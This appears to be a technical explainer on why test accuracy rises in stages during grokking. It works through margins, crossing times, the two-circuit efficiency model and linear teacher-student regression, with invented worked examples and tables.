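# Why test accuracy rises in stages during grokking

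## What grokking looks like and what it means for accuracy to rise in stages

Grokking, also called delayed generalisation, is a pattern that sometimes appears in neural network training. The network learns to answer its training examples early on, but for a long time afterwards it does no better than guessing on examples it has never seen. Then, with no change in the data or the training procedure, it begins to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*.

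Most of the evidence comes from small artificial problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking has little direct bearing on practical deep learning, because attempts to find its textbook form in realistic settings had so far failed. But in small problems, the experimenter knows the rule behind the data and can test the network on every possible case, which makes it practical to study which unseen examples the network gets right first.

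### The original experiment

The best-known run in the paper uses division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96, as a clock does after 12. "3 divided by 5" means the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. That number is 20, because 20 × 5 = 100, which wraps round to 3. With 97 choices for the first number and 96 for the second (which can't be zero), there are 9,312 such equations. Power and colleagues randomly chose half of them for training and kept the rest as a test set.

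The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than a quantity, so the task amounts to filling in the blanks of a half-empty table, which the paper compares to a Sudoku. The network can't fill in the blanks just by storing the 4,656 training answers, but it can fill in all of them if it finds the rule. It was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

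Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. Test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the network answers correctly, changed very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%.

The authors set up this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They allowed it ten times their usual number of steps and left out weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the parameters. Other settings give much shorter delays. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer of the same size on addition modulo 97, again using half the table for training but with weight decay on. Their network fitted the training half in under 300 steps and first reached 100% accuracy on the rest after roughly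 7,000. The two runs also differ in the operation and other settings, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference.

Grokking also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a harder table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on about 25–30% of the data, removing each percentage point increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Over five points, that compounds to a factor of between five and eight. With plentiful data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, so there is little grokking.

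The famous plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis, a common choice for grokking curves because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the delay can span orders of magnitude. On this axis, the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000, but it contains nine-tenths of the run. So test accuracy was rising for most of the run, even though this plot did the most to give grokking its reputation as a sudden event.

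### Logits, margins and loss

To see what happens on the way up, it helps to look beneath the verdict "correct" or "incorrect". For each question the network gives every possible answer a raw score, its logit, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. Write $z_c$ for the logit of the correct answer to test example $i$ and $z_k$ for the logits of the others. The margin of the example at step $t$ is

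$$m_i(t) = z_c(t) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(t).$$

Suppose that on "3 divided by 5" the correct answer, 20, has a logit of 4.0 and the strongest wrong answer has 4.3. The margin is −0.3 and the network is wrong. If further training raises the logit of 20 to 4.4 and leaves the other unchanged, the margin becomes +0.1 and the network is right. Test accuracy is the share of test examples with a positive margin, regardless of the margin's size.

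Training itself works on a smoother quantity, the loss. The network's logits convert into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

$$\ell_i = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k - z_c}\Bigr).$$

With 97 possible answers, that sum has 96 terms, the largest of which is $e^{-m_i}$, so the loss lies between $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$ and $\log(1+96e^{-m_i})$. At a margin of zero, those limits are 0.69 and 4.57. An example can be wrong with a loss barely above 0.69 if the network splits nearly all its probability between the right answer and a single, slightly more likely wrong one. It can also be correct with a loss of nearly 4.57 if the network spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 answers, with the right one slightly ahead.

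Loss and accuracy can thus change quite differently during the same run. Zhao describes a network whose probability on the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while some wrong answer stays slightly ahead. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy stays at zero. Loss can also remain after accuracy is perfect, because a correctly answered example incurs loss until the network puts all its probability on the answer. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) points this out when it distinguishes "grokking in loss" from "grokking in accuracy". In the division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. The logits clearly changed during that period, but test accuracy hardly moved.

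Weight decay adds a penalty to the training objective, which becomes the average training loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ is all the parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps shrinking the parameters after the training loss is almost zero. At the settings Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, it shrinks every parameter by 0.1% at each step, so a parameter that nothing else changes halves in about 700 steps.

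### Accuracy as a count of crossing times

Call the step at which an example's margin turns from negative to positive its crossing time, $\tau_i$. An example that is right from the start has crossing time zero, and one that never comes right has none. If every example stays correct once it has become correct, then with $N$ test examples

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\text{number of examples with } \tau_i \le t}{N}.$$

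This restatement is useful because it turns a question about the shape of the accuracy curve into one about how the crossing times are spread out. The curve is steep where many crossing times lie close together and flat where there are none. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves this relation for a model with two classes and steadily rising margins.

Six invented test examples are enough to show what can happen. Here are three ways of arranging their crossing times.

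| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 9,800 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,200 |
| Ramp | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Steps | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 | 14,800 | 14,900 | 15,000 |

An experimenter who measured test accuracy every 2,000 steps would record the following.

| Training step | 4,500 | 6,500 | 8,500 | 10,500 | 12,500 | 14,500 | 16,500 |
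|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Steps | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A jump is one near-vertical rise, a ramp is a continuous climb, and steps are rises with plateaus between them. With only six examples, the ramp also has small steps, but in a test set of 4,656 each example is worth about 0.02 percentage points, so the steps are too small to see. A visible plateau on a real curve requires a gap in the crossing times with a sizeable group of examples on either side. The curve's apparent shape also depends on how often the experimenter measures accuracy. The jump in the table takes 400 training steps, and a check every 50 steps would have caught it halfway.

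The condition that examples stay correct may not always hold. Power and colleagues did not see test accuracy fall and recover in their runs, which gives the condition some support, but total accuracy could stay steady while some examples become wrong and others become right. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained 25 standard two-layer transformers on modular addition for 50,000 steps each. All 25 passed 95% test accuracy, and 22 of them were later back at 95% or below on at least one check. By the end, 23 were above 95%, so most of the relapsed runs had recovered. A slip from 96% to 94% counts as a relapse here, so the count doesn't show how many examples flipped back. High learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each step, can make accuracy swing rapidly across a threshold. For that reason, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape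 Geometry* (2026) dates grokking only from three successive readings above the threshold.

When examples flip back from correct to incorrect, the identity becomes a pair of bounds. Accuracy at step $t$ is at most the share of examples that have been correct at least once by then, and at least the share that are correct from then on. Crossing times still describe the curve well if the two shares are close, but if they are far apart, a dip or plateau may come from examples that the network gets wrong again, which an explanation of when examples first become correct would miss.

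### Why some examples come right before others

When test accuracy climbs slowly, the network answers some unseen examples correctly thousands of steps before others. In the million-step division run, the gap was probably hundreds of thousands of steps. This is surprising because division modulo 97 is a single rule, no harder to apply to one pair of numbers than to another. If training replaces memorised answers with that rule, we would expect the network to start getting all the unseen pairs right at about the same time. The simplest model of the change, with one memorising and one generalising circuit (a circuit is a part of the network's computation), does predict a jump. Why, then, does the network get some examples right so much earlier than others?

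For some tasks, it is easy to guess why accuracy would rise in stages. One operation that Power and colleagues tried divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. A network might well learn one case before the other, and accuracy would then stay near 50% for a while. Plain division has no such split, at least none visible from outside the network.

Why accuracy rises in stages is a different question from the better-known one of why grokking happens late. Lateness, duration and plateaus can vary separately, so an explanation of one need not explain the others. In the invented examples, the jump, the ramp and the steps all have an average crossing time of 10,000, so they are equally late on average. But the jump takes 400 training steps, while the ramp takes 10,000. The ramp and the steps begin and end together, but only the steps have a plateau.

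There is a good deal of theory about the delay in grokking. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), for instance, proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with weight decay. The training error falls early, while the test error stays large for a long time before it falls too. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) summarises the result as a delay that grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$ when the weight decay $\lambda$ is weak, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. However, the theorem describes the average error, which can be the same for two sets of examples with very different crossing times.

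The duration of the rise needs its own measurement. Notsawo and colleagues record the step at which test accuracy first leaves zero and the step at which it first reaches 100%. The difference is the length of the rise. Their starting point is too early if taken literally, because a network that guesses gets about one answer in 97 right, so a threshold somewhat above chance would work better. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits an S-shaped curve to the accuracy and extracts one number for when the rise happens and another for how sharp it is. An S-curve has only one rise, so the fit can't show a pause.

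Many experimenters date grokking by the first training step at which test accuracy passes some threshold, which also hides pauses. Zhao warns that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the delay they report. The effect is far larger when accuracy plateaus. At a threshold of 95%, the ramp and the steps in the table both grok at step 15,000, and the jump groks at step 10,200. At a threshold of 50%, the steps grok first, at step 5,200, followed by the ramp at step 9,000 and the jump at step 10,000.

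## A model with one memorising and one generalising circuit

The clearest case of a predicted jump comes from a small simulation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Varma, Shah and colleagues built it to find out what is enough to produce grokking. They propose three ingredients: the task has both a generalising solution and a memorising one, the generalising solution produces the same logits with smaller parameters, and it takes longer to learn. The simulation has only four adjustable numbers and no neural network, and they present it as a check on the ingredients rather than a forecast of real training curves.

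### Two lookup tables

Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. For each question, a table gives one answer a logit of 1 and every other answer a logit of 0. The generalising table picks the right answer to every question. The memorising table picks the right answer to the training questions and a wrong answer to every test question. The model adds the two tables together with weights $w_G$ and $w_M$, so the logit of answer $k$ to question $x$ is

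$$z_k(x) = w_G\,G_k(x) + w_M\,M_k(x),$$

where $G_k(x)$ and $M_k(x)$ are the entries of the two tables. Training changes the weights but never the tables.

There are 113 possible answers. On a training question, both tables give the right answer, so its logit is $w_G + w_M$. On a test question, the right answer has a logit of $w_G$, the memorising table's wrong answer has $w_M$, and the other 111 have 0. The training loss therefore depends only on the sum of the weights, while test accuracy depends on which weight is larger.

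### Why the generalising circuit wins, and why it wins late

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters). Weight decay penalises this norm, so if two circuits fit the training data equally well, training can lower the total penalty by moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

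In the simulation, the generalising table has a norm of $P_G = 1$ and the memorising table has a norm of $P_M = 2$ when each has a weight of 1. At weight $w$, a table's norm is $w^{1/\kappa}P$, with $\kappa = 1.2$. This form is based on a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, in which multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^\kappa$. The penalty is proportional to the squared norm, so doubling a weight makes its penalty about 3.2 times as large.

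A memorising circuit would be expected to need a larger parameter norm than a generalising one because it has to store every training example separately, whereas a rule covers new examples without any extra storage. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some of the networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. The more examples these networks had to store, the larger the norm they needed to reach a given logit. Networks that had generalised needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. Memorising can require the smaller norm when there are few examples, so there should be a critical training set size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient.

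Efficiency explains why the generalising circuit wins in the end but not why it takes so long. For that, the simulation makes each weight a product of two factors, $w = uv$. A small training step changes $u$ in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$, so the weight grows at a rate of

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)\,F,$$

where $F$ is the push that the weight receives from the training loss and weight decay. Each circuit starts with one factor at 0. The other factor starts at 1 for the memorising circuit but at only 0.005 for the generalising one. At the very beginning $F$ is the same for both, so the memorising weight grows $1/0.005^2 = 40{,}000$ times as fast.

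The memorising circuit soon fits the training data, but weight decay stops it from growing large enough to eliminate the training loss. The remaining loss keeps increasing $w_G$. As its two small factors grow, each speeds up the growth of the other, until weight decay slows them both. In the simulation, $w_G$ begins to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then takes over from $w_M$.

Grokking in this model depends on both efficiency and the slow start. When Varma and colleagues gave the two circuits the same starting factors, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking. When they instead raised the generalising table's norm to 4, test loss never fell.

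### Why every test example flips at once

The margin on a test example is the logit of the right answer minus that of the memorising table's wrong answer:

$$m = w_G - w_M.$$

This formula gives the same margin for every test question, so the model starts answering all of them correctly at the same step, when $w_G$ passes $w_M$.

The table below shows this change using invented weights that always add up to 9. The losses exclude the weight-decay penalty, and the last column gives the squared norm that the penalty acts on.

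| $w_M$ | $w_G$ | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.014 | 7.04 | 0% | 129 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.014 | 3.28 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.014 | 1.75 | 0% | 69 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.014 | 0.75 | 100% | 55 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.014 | 0.28 | 100% | 45 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 100% | 36 |

Training loss is the same in every row, and the weights move from one row to the next only because doing so lowers the norm. Test loss falls gradually, but test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between the third and fourth rows. This jump would happen within a single training step however slowly the weights were changing. The published plots of the simulation don't show it because they only include losses.

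The memorising weight doesn't go to zero. Moving its last unit to the generalising circuit, giving $w_G = 9$ and $w_M = 0$, would raise the squared norm from 36 to about 39, because increasing the large weight adds more to the norm than removing the small one subtracts. Varma and colleagues prove that both circuits keep nonzero weight whenever $\kappa$ is below 2. With their settings, the formula in the proof gives a final ratio of $w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^3 = 8$.

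Test accuracy in real networks doesn't jump like this. *ExPLAIND* (2025) trained a transformer on the same addition task. By about step 800, training accuracy was almost perfect, but test accuracy was still near zero. Test accuracy then rose, reaching 100% at step 1,939.

### Varma's explanation of the intermediate stages

In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's two lead authors, described this mismatch as a place where the theory breaks down. The toy model goes straight from 0% to 100%, he said, but real accuracy "goes through 50% before getting to 100%". He attributed this to the generalising circuit making more confident predictions on some data points than on others, so that it overtakes the memorising circuit on some test examples while it is still behind on the rest.

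He added that the same variation is why cleanup (the late fading of the memorising circuit) is necessary. Even when the two circuits are about equally strong overall, the memorising circuit determines the model's answer on the examples where the generalising circuit is least confident. The model gets those examples right only once the memorising circuit has faded.

This was a remark in conversation, not a measured result. The paper compares the strength of the two circuits across whole runs but doesn't track their confidence on individual test examples as accuracy rises.

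### One ratio, many thresholds

The remark is easy to turn into a formula, though the formula is an extension of the published model and doesn't appear in the paper. For test example $i$, take the wrong answer that the memorising circuit favours. Let $c_i$ be that answer's lead over the right answer in the memorising circuit when $w_M = 1$. Let $g_i$ be the right answer's lead over the same wrong answer in the generalising circuit when $w_G = 1$. As long as no other wrong answer has a higher total logit, the margin is

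$$m_i = w_G\,g_i - w_M\,c_i.$$

With $g_i$ positive, the example is correct when

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} > r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{c_i}{g_i}.$$

Each example now has its own threshold $r_i$, and test accuracy is the share of examples whose threshold is below the current ratio $w_G/w_M$. In the original model every $g_i$ and $c_i$ is 1, so every threshold is 1 and accuracy jumps when the ratio passes 1. If several wrong answers compete on an example, each sets a threshold, and the ratio must exceed the highest one for the model to classify the example correctly.

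The memorising circuit is equally confident on all five invented examples below, and only the generalising circuit's confidence varies, as in Varma's remark.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_i$ | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| $c_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold $r_i$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

At a ratio of 0.7, only the first example is correct, and accuracy is 20%. At 1.1 the first three are correct, which makes 60%. At 2.1 all five are. Suppose the weights reach those ratios like this:

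| Stage | $w_G$ | $w_M$ | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising circuit growing | 2.94 | 4.20 | 0.7 | 20% |
| Generalising circuit fully grown | 4.62 | 4.20 | 1.1 | 60% |
| Memorising circuit fading | 4.62 | 3.30 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Memorising circuit faded further | 4.62 | 2.20 | 2.1 | 100% |

The generalising circuit doesn't change from the second row on, so on example 5 it gives the right answer a lead of 4.62 × 0.5 = 2.31 in each of the last three rows. The margin is 2.31 − 4.20 = −1.89 when the memorising weight $w_M$ is 4.20, and 2.31 − 2.20 = +0.11 when it is 2.20. The model starts to get the last two examples right only because $w_M$ shrinks.

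One real run in Varma and colleagues' appendix looks similar, although it shows loss rather than accuracy. After about step 4,000, the generalising circuit's logit for the right answer was falling and the memorising circuit's was already near zero, yet test loss kept improving. They infer that the memorising circuit's wrong answers on the test questions were still getting weaker.

The formula also corrects one part of Varma's account. Accuracy can be perfect while the memorising circuit remains, as long as the ratio has passed the highest threshold. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising. Without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, networks could reach nearly 100% test accuracy and still reproduce the false training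 answers. The networks were clearly still memorising, but this had too little effect on unseen sums to change their answers. In the formula, that corresponds to small values of $c_i$.

The shape of the accuracy curve depends on how the thresholds are spread out and how the ratio changes over time. An example's crossing time is the step at which the ratio reaches its threshold, so if the ratio climbs steadily, accuracy plateaus only where there is a gap in the thresholds. A plateau can also appear without a gap if the ratio stops rising for a while, which is roughly how Varma and colleagues explain some of the long pauses they saw at middling accuracy.

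The final ratio limits how far accuracy can rise. At the simulation's final ratio of 8, all five examples are correct. If the memorising table's norm were only 1.2 times the generalising table's, the ratio would settle at $1.2^3$, or about 1.7, and example 5 would stay wrong. Memorising more examples takes a larger norm, so the extended model predicts that final accuracy rises through intermediate values as the training set grows.

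### Accuracy and the ratio in trained networks

The paper's appendix has data on this prediction. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 sums and trained them further on between 390 and 1,494 of those sums. When the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorising and test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. At intermediate sizes, individual networks settled at middling accuracy. As the subset grows, final accuracy changes smoothly, and the ratio between the two circuits' logits for the right answer rises steadily over six orders of magnitude.

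Varma and colleagues remark that one might expect a smooth curve if the generalising circuit became "stronger on a smoothly increasing number of inputs". This is close to the idea that each example has its own threshold. Networks that settle at intermediate accuracy are hard to explain without that idea, because a network with the same threshold for every example could finish only at 0% or 100%, apart from an exact tie.

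Elsewhere, the paper describes accuracy as changing sharply with the ratio. This need not contradict the experiment, because a sharp change can occur within a small part of its millionfold range. The five invented examples go from all wrong to all right as the ratio rises from 0.6 to just over 2.0, a little more than threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a twelfth of the experiment's range.

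Still, this is indirect evidence about how accuracy rises during grokking. Each point in these plots is a network that has finished training, so the plots don't show how accuracy changes within a run. The paper also plots the ratio and the accuracy separately against the size of the subset, so it doesn't show how accuracy depends on the ratio.

The way Varma and colleagues separate the circuits is also a problem. Networks that have grokked modular addition give each candidate answer $k$ to $a + b$ a logit made up of cosine waves in $a + b - k$. Varma and colleagues attribute the part of the logits that fits this pattern to the generalising circuit and the rest to the memorising circuit. They warn that this tends to overstate the generalising circuit's output and understate the memorising circuit's.

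The split has a more specific drawback for Varma's explanation. The cosine part depends only on how far a candidate answer is from the right one, so it gives the right answer exactly the same logit on all 12,769 sums. If the real generalising circuit favours the right answer more strongly on some sums than on others, the split puts that difference in the remainder and counts it as memorising. $g_i$ can still vary under this split, because the cosine part gives some wrong answers logits closer to the right answer's than others, and the memorising circuit may favour a high-scoring wrong answer on one sum and a low-scoring one on another.

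### What the two circuits leave unexplained

The formula takes the thresholds as given and doesn't explain why $g_i$ and $c_i$ should differ between sums that follow the same rule. Without independent measurements, one can always choose thresholds that fit a given accuracy curve.

The toy model also groks only with weight decay. Without it, the gradient of the training loss is the same for both weights, because the loss depends only on their sum, so the two pairs of factors follow the same update rule. The generalising pair therefore stays at its initial 0.005 times the size of the memorising pair, and the ratio $w_G/w_M$ stays at 0.000025. Yet the million-step division run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and its test accuracy did eventually rise.

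Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has some other built-in tendency that favours the generalising circuit in the same way, but more weakly. If each example has its own threshold, the model would get examples right in the same order whatever raised the ratio. The explanation of the intermediate stages could therefore be correct even if efficiency does not drive grokking.

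A harder problem for the formula is that real circuits change as they grow. In the interview, Varma called the assumption of two independent circuits "completely unrealistic". He expects a network to move through a series of different memorising circuits rather than gradually weaken a single one, and he thinks several generalising circuits may compete as well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a generalising solution that changes during training. It reports that memorisation gives way to two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines what the network has learned. If the noise affects some sums more than others, the thresholds will shift as test accuracy rises. The network could then start getting an example right without any change in the overall balance between the circuits.

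### A measurement that would test the explanation

Testing the explanation would require each circuit's logits for every test example at many points during the rise. Networks with one hidden layer make this possible because each output is a sum of contributions from individual neurons. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) divides the neurons of such a network into a generalising set and a memorising set and computes an output for each. Apart from a constant that appears in both, the two outputs add up to the output of the whole network, as the two tables do in the toy model.

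There is evidence that this division can reflect real differences in function. Doshi and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely their weights followed a single repeating wave, the pattern expected in the generalising solution. When they removed neurons from the bottom of the ranking, the network reproduced fewer of the false training answers but stayed accurate on the test set. Removing neurons from the top lowered test accuracy but left the memorised answers largely intact.

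Applying the same division to a network just before its test accuracy starts to rise would give $g_i$ and $c_i$ for every test example, up to a common scale. Ranking the examples by $c_i/g_i$ would then predict the order in which the network starts to get them right. If the actual order correlated only weakly with this ranking, either the circuits change too much during the rise for fixed thresholds to be useful, or the division doesn't capture the circuits that matter.

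A second test could stop training halfway through the rise in test accuracy. The experimenter would then scale down the output of the memorising neurons, with no further training, and measure test accuracy again. For the five invented examples at a ratio of 1.1, cutting the memorising output by a quarter should raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, and halving it should raise accuracy to 100%. If accuracy in a real network hardly changed, a fading memorising circuit couldn't be causing the rest of the rise.

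The transformers that Varma studied would be harder to test in this way. He told Filan that the two circuits definitely don't occupy separate sets of parameters, and that much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights before and after a network generalises. Doshi and colleagues' training data also included false answers, so some neurons remained necessary for memorisation, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary grokking run.

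## Linear regression in which an answer counts as correct within a tolerance

To use the two-circuit formula, we have to assume how thresholds vary across test examples, but in linear regression we can calculate this. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) derives how the training loss, test loss and accuracy of a linear regression model change over time. It finds that test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy, even though the model has no circuits and never changes abruptly.

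### The student, the teacher and the tolerance

Each example is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The correct answer is $T\cdot x$, a weighted sum of these numbers using the fixed weights $T$ of a "teacher". The "student" has the same form but starts with different random weights $S$. It learns by gradient descent on the squared error over $n$ training examples, and to solve the task, its $d$ weights only need to reach the teacher's values.

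The gap between the two sets of weights is $D = S - T$, so the student's error on $x$ is $D\cdot x$. The answers are real numbers, which the student will almost never match exactly, so Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The error is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance $\lVert D\rVert^2$. This variance is also the average squared error on new examples, which is the test loss $L$. An answer is correct when the error lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, or $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ standard deviations. Hence

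$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\bigl(|D\cdot x| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\bigr) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf, the error function, is defined so that $\operatorname{erf}(k/\sqrt2)$ is the chance that a normal variable falls within $k$ standard deviations of its mean.

When the test loss is $100\varepsilon$, the tolerance covers a tenth of a standard deviation on either side of zero, and accuracy is 8%. At $4\varepsilon$ it covers half a standard deviation, and accuracy is 38%. At $\varepsilon$ accuracy is 68%, and at $\varepsilon/4$ it is 95%. The student's loss therefore has to fall 400-fold, or about 8.6 halvings, for accuracy to rise from 8% to 95%.

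The rise is this drawn out because inputs differ in how closely they line up with the remaining gap $D$. Let the error on test example $i$ be $\sqrt{L}\,u_i$. The example is correct when $L$ is below $\varepsilon/u_i^2$, so an example with $u_i = 0.1$ becomes correct once the loss falls below $100\varepsilon$, while one with $u_i = 2$ becomes correct only below $\varepsilon/4$. $D$ changes direction as it shrinks, which changes each $u_i$, so an example can go from correct to incorrect even while total accuracy rises. If $D$ kept the same direction, each $u_i$ would stay fixed and the examples would become correct in a fixed order. The formula gives the share of examples that are correct at each moment, but not which ones.

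In the same model, accuracy rises almost in a jump when each example has many outputs. Levi and colleagues also solve the case in which the student produces several numbers and an answer counts as correct when their average squared error is within $\varepsilon$. With 50 outputs, their formula implies that accuracy climbs from 8% to 95% while the loss falls by less than half. An average over 50 squared errors varies much less between examples than a single squared error does, so the examples come within the tolerance at more similar times.

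### Why the test loss lags behind

In any finite training set, the inputs happen to vary more in some directions than in others. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $\nu$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the gap by a factor of $e^{-2\eta\nu t}$ after $t$ steps. With the starting weights that Levi and colleagues use, both losses begin at 1 and then follow

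$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \text{average of } \nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \approx \text{average of } e^{-4\eta\nu t},$$

where the averages run over all directions. The student learns slowly along a direction with small $\nu$, and errors in that direction add little to the training loss. New examples vary equally in every direction, so the same errors count in full towards the test loss.

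The ratio of input dimension to training examples, $\rho = d/n$, determines how small $\nu$ can get. When $d$ and $n$ are large and $\rho$ is below 1, the smallest $\nu$ is $(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$. Late in training, the test loss is $1/(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ times the training loss. For a student with 1,000 weights, this factor is about 2 with 10,000 training examples and about 380 with 1,111.

Levi and colleagues measure the delay from the step at which training accuracy reaches 95% to the step at which test accuracy does. When the tolerance is very small, it is approximately

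$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\sqrt\rho)\bigr)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\rho)^2}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives 41 steps for $\rho = 0.1$ and about 56,000 steps for $\rho = 0.9$. The delay grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

When $\rho$ is above 1, there are fewer training examples than weights, so the training data contain no information about the teacher's weights in some directions. The gap between student and teacher in those directions never closes, and the test loss levels off at $1 - 1/\rho$. At $\rho = 1.5$ and a tolerance of 0.001, test accuracy would end at about 4%. Weight decay can help by shrinking the student's starting weights in those directions. *To Grok Grokking* proves its result for models like this, with many more weights than examples. But weight decay also pulls the student away from the teacher's weights, which leaves some permanent loss, so final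 test accuracy stays below 100% if the tolerance is tight enough.

*To Grok Grokking* calls the analysis by Levi and colleagues non-rigorous. The analysis relies on approximations for large $d$ and $n$, and it treats the initial gap as equally large in every direction. Still, its predicted curves closely match simulations with 1,000 inputs, with no parameters adjusted to improve the fit.

### The same rise on two time axes

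The table applies these formulas to one of the simulated settings, with $\rho = 0.9$, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001. It gives the approximate step at which the model reaches each accuracy.

| Loss | Accuracy | Step on training examples | Step on test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100\varepsilon$ | 8% | 50 | 420 |
| $4\varepsilon$ | 38% | 430 | 7,900 |
| $\varepsilon$ | 68% | 1,050 | 14,700 |
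| $\varepsilon/4$ | 95% | 2,400 | 22,900 |

The delay at 95% is about 20,500 steps, but the formula for very small tolerances gives 56,000, so a tolerance of 0.001 is too large for that formula to be accurate here.

On a linear time axis, test accuracy rises in nearly a straight line. It gains 30 percentage points in 7,500 steps, another 30 in 6,800 and the next 27 in 8,200. There is also no flat stretch before the rise, as test accuracy is already about 17% when training accuracy reaches 95%.

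The same numbers look like grokking on a logarithmic axis. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 100,000, the first 7,900 steps take up 78% of its width, and test accuracy rises slowly to 38% over that part of the axis. Accuracy then reaches 95% within the next 9% of the width.

Tightening the tolerance makes the rise look even more sudden. Late in training the loss falls almost exponentially, so suppose it starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 steps. With a tolerance of 0.001, accuracy climbs from 8% at about step 3,300 to 95% at about step 12,000. With a tolerance of $10^{-10}$, it climbs from 8% at about step 26,600 to 95% at about step 35,200. Both climbs last about 8,600 steps, but the second looks far steeper on a logarithmic axis because it covers only a 1.3-fold range of steps, compared with 3.6-fold for the first.

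Larger starting weights have the same effect as a tighter tolerance. Levi and colleagues show that multiplying the student's initial weights by $\alpha$ multiplies both losses by $(1+\alpha^2)/2$, so starting with weights ten times as large is equivalent to making the tolerance about 50 times as strict.

### Longer delays and less sharp rises

The S-shaped fit in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* uses the same error function, this time as a function of training time:

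$$\text{accuracy}(t) = a\,\operatorname{erf}\bigl(s\,(t - t^*)\bigr) + b.$$

Here $t^*$ is the step at which accuracy is halfway through its rise, and $s$ measures how steep the rise is. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the range, which starts at 0% for regression and at 50% for a question with two possible answers. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues fit one curve to training accuracy and another to test accuracy.

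From the two fits they calculate a relative delay, $t^*_{\text{test}}/t^*_{\text{train}} - 1$. If training accuracy is halfway through its rise at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 5,000, the relative delay is 4. They also define two measures of sharpness. Absolute sharpness is the steepest slope of the test curve, in accuracy per step, and relative sharpness is that slope divided by the steepest slope of the training curve. If both curves rise slowly, absolute sharpness is low, but relative sharpness could still be high.

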